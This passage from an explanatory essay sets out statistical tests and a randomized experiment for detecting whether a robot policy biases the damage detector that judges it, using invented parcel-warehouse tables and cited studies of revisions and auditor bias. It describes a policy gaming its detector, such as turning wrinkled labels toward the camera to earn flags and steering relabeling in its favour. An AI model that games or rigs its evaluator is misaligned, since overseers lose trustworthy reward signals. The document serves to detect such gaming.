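Several changes can also have a single cause. In August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of the jobs added in May from 144,000 to 19,000, and its estimate for June from 147,000 to 14,000. The government then fired the head of the bureau. In *Payroll employment revisions indicate a slowing labor market*, Horrigan (2025), the president of an employment research institute, called the firing unjustified and attributed the revisions to the economy. If one slowdown lowered both figures, the second revision adds little evidence of bias beyond the first.

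### Slow repair of an old fault

A detector's changes can also consistently favour the policy because the developers are gradually fixing one large fault. Each batch of corrected labels removes some of the wrong flags on scuffed tape, so the robot benefits from every update.

Forecasters often correct their errors this slowly. Mankiw and Shapiro cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that successive revisions to many kinds of forecast tended to go in the same direction. Mankiw and Shapiro found no significant sign of this in the US growth figures, but Walsh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found one using nearly the same data and a slightly different regression. When the first revision raised estimated growth by 1 point, the final figure tended to be about 1.1 points higher still. Even with about 30 quarters of data, the result depended on small choices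 in the analysis, and few detectors have that many versions.

In the next invented example, both slow repair and laundering remove flags in every update.

| Flags per 100 parcels | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffed tape only | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Split corner | 60 | 54 | 48 | 42 | 36 | 30 |

The correct number of flags is 0 for scuffed tape and 100 for split corners, so the detector is becoming more accurate on tape and less accurate on corners. The developers need adjudicated labels to know this. The tape changes also shrink as the fault disappears, but that alone is weak evidence of repair, because laundering would also slow down as fewer flags were left to remove.

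A change in the robot's behaviour gives better evidence. Suppose the warehouse replaces the gripper with suction cups after version 3, and the robot starts tearing lids instead of crushing corners. The tape repair should continue as before. If laundering was causing the corner errors, they should stop growing once the old corner photographs have left the queue, and new errors should appear on torn lids.

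The regression can also separate the two explanations. The developers add a term for how far the old version's verdicts on each kind of parcel were from the adjudicated ones. Slow repair should produce changes that correlate with this remaining error. If the changes still favour the kinds of parcel the robot produces most after the error is accounted for, repair is a less likely explanation.

Another test uses the whole series. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that an ideal reasoner's beliefs move, on average, only as much as the reasoner's uncertainty falls. For a probability p that a parcel is damaged, this means

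average total of (change in p)² = average fall in p(1 − p)

Suppose the detector's probability for one kind of corner goes from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The squared changes add up to 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. But the uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen. This could happen to an ideal reasoner once, but not on average over many kinds of parcel.

A slow repair can fail this test too, so a failure shows only that the detector is using its evidence inefficiently. Noise also inflates the result. Akke and colleagues note that each step adds twice the noise variance. A noise variance of 0.01 would therefore add 0.08 over four steps, half of the total here.

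Developers should run all these tests on the changes between successive versions, not on each version's distance from the latest one. If customer returns in the autumn reveal a kind of damage that every version since spring has missed, those versions all share that error, even though each may have made the best use of the evidence available at the time. Mankiw and Shapiro make the same point about growth estimates, whose final values arrive long after the early ones.

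### An experiment with two policies

An experiment in which developers choose at random which policy supplies the cases can show what would have happened with a different policy, something a series of past versions can't show. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a concept detector, but researchers have done something similar with people.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, the researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. Because both groups scored the same files, differences between the offenders can't explain the gap.

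To test the detector, the developers need two policies that benefit from opposite errors. One can be the parcel robot, which gains when the detector passes a damaged parcel. The other can be a sorting robot that earns a point for each parcel the detector flags. Suppose version 1 sometimes mistakes a wrinkled address label for a tear, so the sorting robot has learned to turn these labels towards the camera.

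The experiment then runs as follows:

1. The developers train both robots against version 1 and freeze their policies.
2. For each retraining, they choose at random which robot supplies the parcels that staff relabel. They keep the number of parcels, the instructions and the rest of the training data the same.
3. They retrain the detector from the same starting point with a new random seed.
4. They run every retrained detector on one fixed set of parcels with adjudicated labels. The set includes parcels from both robots and from people.
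5. For each robot, they check whether the detector makes more errors in that robot's favour when that robot supplied the cases.

The opposed interests help rule out a general change in the staff's standards. If the staff become more lenient about everything, the detector will pass more damaged parcels whichever robot supplied the cases, and comparing the two arms will cancel out the increase. If the parcel robot's cases are simply harder to label, the detector should make more errors on them in both directions, not only errors that help the robot.

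### Why the detectors' verdicts are not enough

The developers can't skip the adjudicated labels and just compare how many parcels each arm's detectors flag, because the detectors will differ even if every label is correct. Unriggability implies that the expected result should be the same whichever policy supplies the cases, but that expectation averages over everything that might turn out to be true. In a real warehouse, the facts about a given parcel are fixed, and each arm learns most about the parcels its own robot produces.

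The table shows an invented result for 1,000 of the parcel robot's parcels, of which 200 are damaged. The sorting robot rarely shows the taped side of a parcel to the camera, so its cases do little to fix the tape fault.

| Who supplied the cases | Parcels flagged | Damaged parcels passed | Sound parcels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting robot | 140 | 140 | 80 |
| Parcel robot, with correct labels | 70 | 135 | 5 |
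| Parcel robot, with laundering | 70 | 190 | 60 |

In both of the lower rows, the parcel robot's cases halve the number of flags. The average signed gap is also the same in both, at 0.130, because (135 − 5) / 1,000 and (190 − 60) / 1,000 are equal. To tell the rows apart, the developers have to count the two kinds of error separately, as in the earlier audits. With correct labels, the share of damaged parcels that the detector passes falls from 70% to 67.5%. With laundering, it rises to 95%.

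Correct labels should reduce the errors that favour the robot supplying the cases, so the expected effect is zero or negative. A clearly positive effect is strong evidence that something in the relabeling favours that robot's policy.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) also measured the direction of errors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a new system and had independent technicians repeat some of the measurements in both groups. Under the old system, the auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the technicians', and 29% falsely showed the factory meeting the standard. The new system made such false readings 80% less likely.

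But the new system assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, checked their work and later rewarded accuracy, so the experiment couldn't show how much each change contributed. The detector experiment has a similar problem, because a robot that supplies the cases affects both which parcels the detector learns from and how staff label them.

To separate these effects, the developers can again swap in adjudicated labels, this time in half of the retrainings in each arm. Any effect that remains in that half comes from parameter steering.

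A third arm of the experiment could retrain the detector only on parcels handled by people, so that the robot couldn't influence it through the cases it supplies. Armstrong and colleagues propose a similar method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, in which the agent follows the reward function that would have been learned if a fixed default policy had been acting instead. But people crush few corners, so the detector would learn little about the damage the robot causes.

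### How many retrainings, and when to stop

The unit of the experiment is the retraining, since testing each detector on more parcels doesn't reduce the variation between retrainings. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the 5% level, the developers need roughly

retrainings per arm = 16 × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between retrainings in the same arm. If the share of damaged parcels passed varies by 3 percentage points between retrainings, detecting a 3-point effect takes about 16 retrainings per arm, and a 1.5-point effect takes about 64. Akke and colleagues ran each of their conditions 15 times, and when they estimated uncertainty in the models' choices they resampled whole runs, not single decisions.

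Each retraining also needs its own batch of relabeled parcels. If the developers used one batch per arm and changed only the seed, they would learn very little about relabeling beyond those two batches. With 16 retrainings per arm and 300 parcels per batch, the staff would have to relabel 9,600 parcels, which takes about 53 hours at 20 seconds each.

Both ways of assigning staff to the two arms have drawbacks. If the same people label for both, a standard that loosened on the parcel robot's batches may carry over to the sorting robot's, which would hide part of the effect. If each person labels for only one arm, the two groups may have had different standards from the start, and the real sample size becomes the number of people. With three people in each arm, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value from shuffling them is .05. With four in each arm,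 it is 1/70, or about .014.

The developers should decide on the number of retrainings before they start. If they check the results at five equally spaced points and stop as soon as one check is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. They can still check five times if they require a p-value below about .016 each time, which keeps the overall chance near 5%.

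A series of released versions has no planned end, so it needs a different rule. One option is an imaginary bet in which the stake is a martingale if the odds are fair. The developers start with a stake of 1 and, before each update, bet 60% of the current stake that the gain will be above the median of the shuffled retrainings. A favourable update multiplies the stake by 1.6, and an unfavourable one by 0.4.

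If each update is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, regardless of earlier updates, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the series lasts. The developers can therefore check after every update and stop whenever they like. Seven favourable updates in a row would take the stake past 20, as would nine out of ten, but a slow repair could also take it that far.

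The experiment described here covers only one round of relabeling and retraining. To find out whether a small bias builds up, the developers would have to let each robot train on its new detector, supply new cases and repeat. Each series of rounds counts as a single observation. Five rounds with 16 series per arm would take 160 detector retrainings and nearly as many rounds of robot training. The one-round version takes a fifth as many retrainings but could miss a bias that starts small and grows as the robot adapts.
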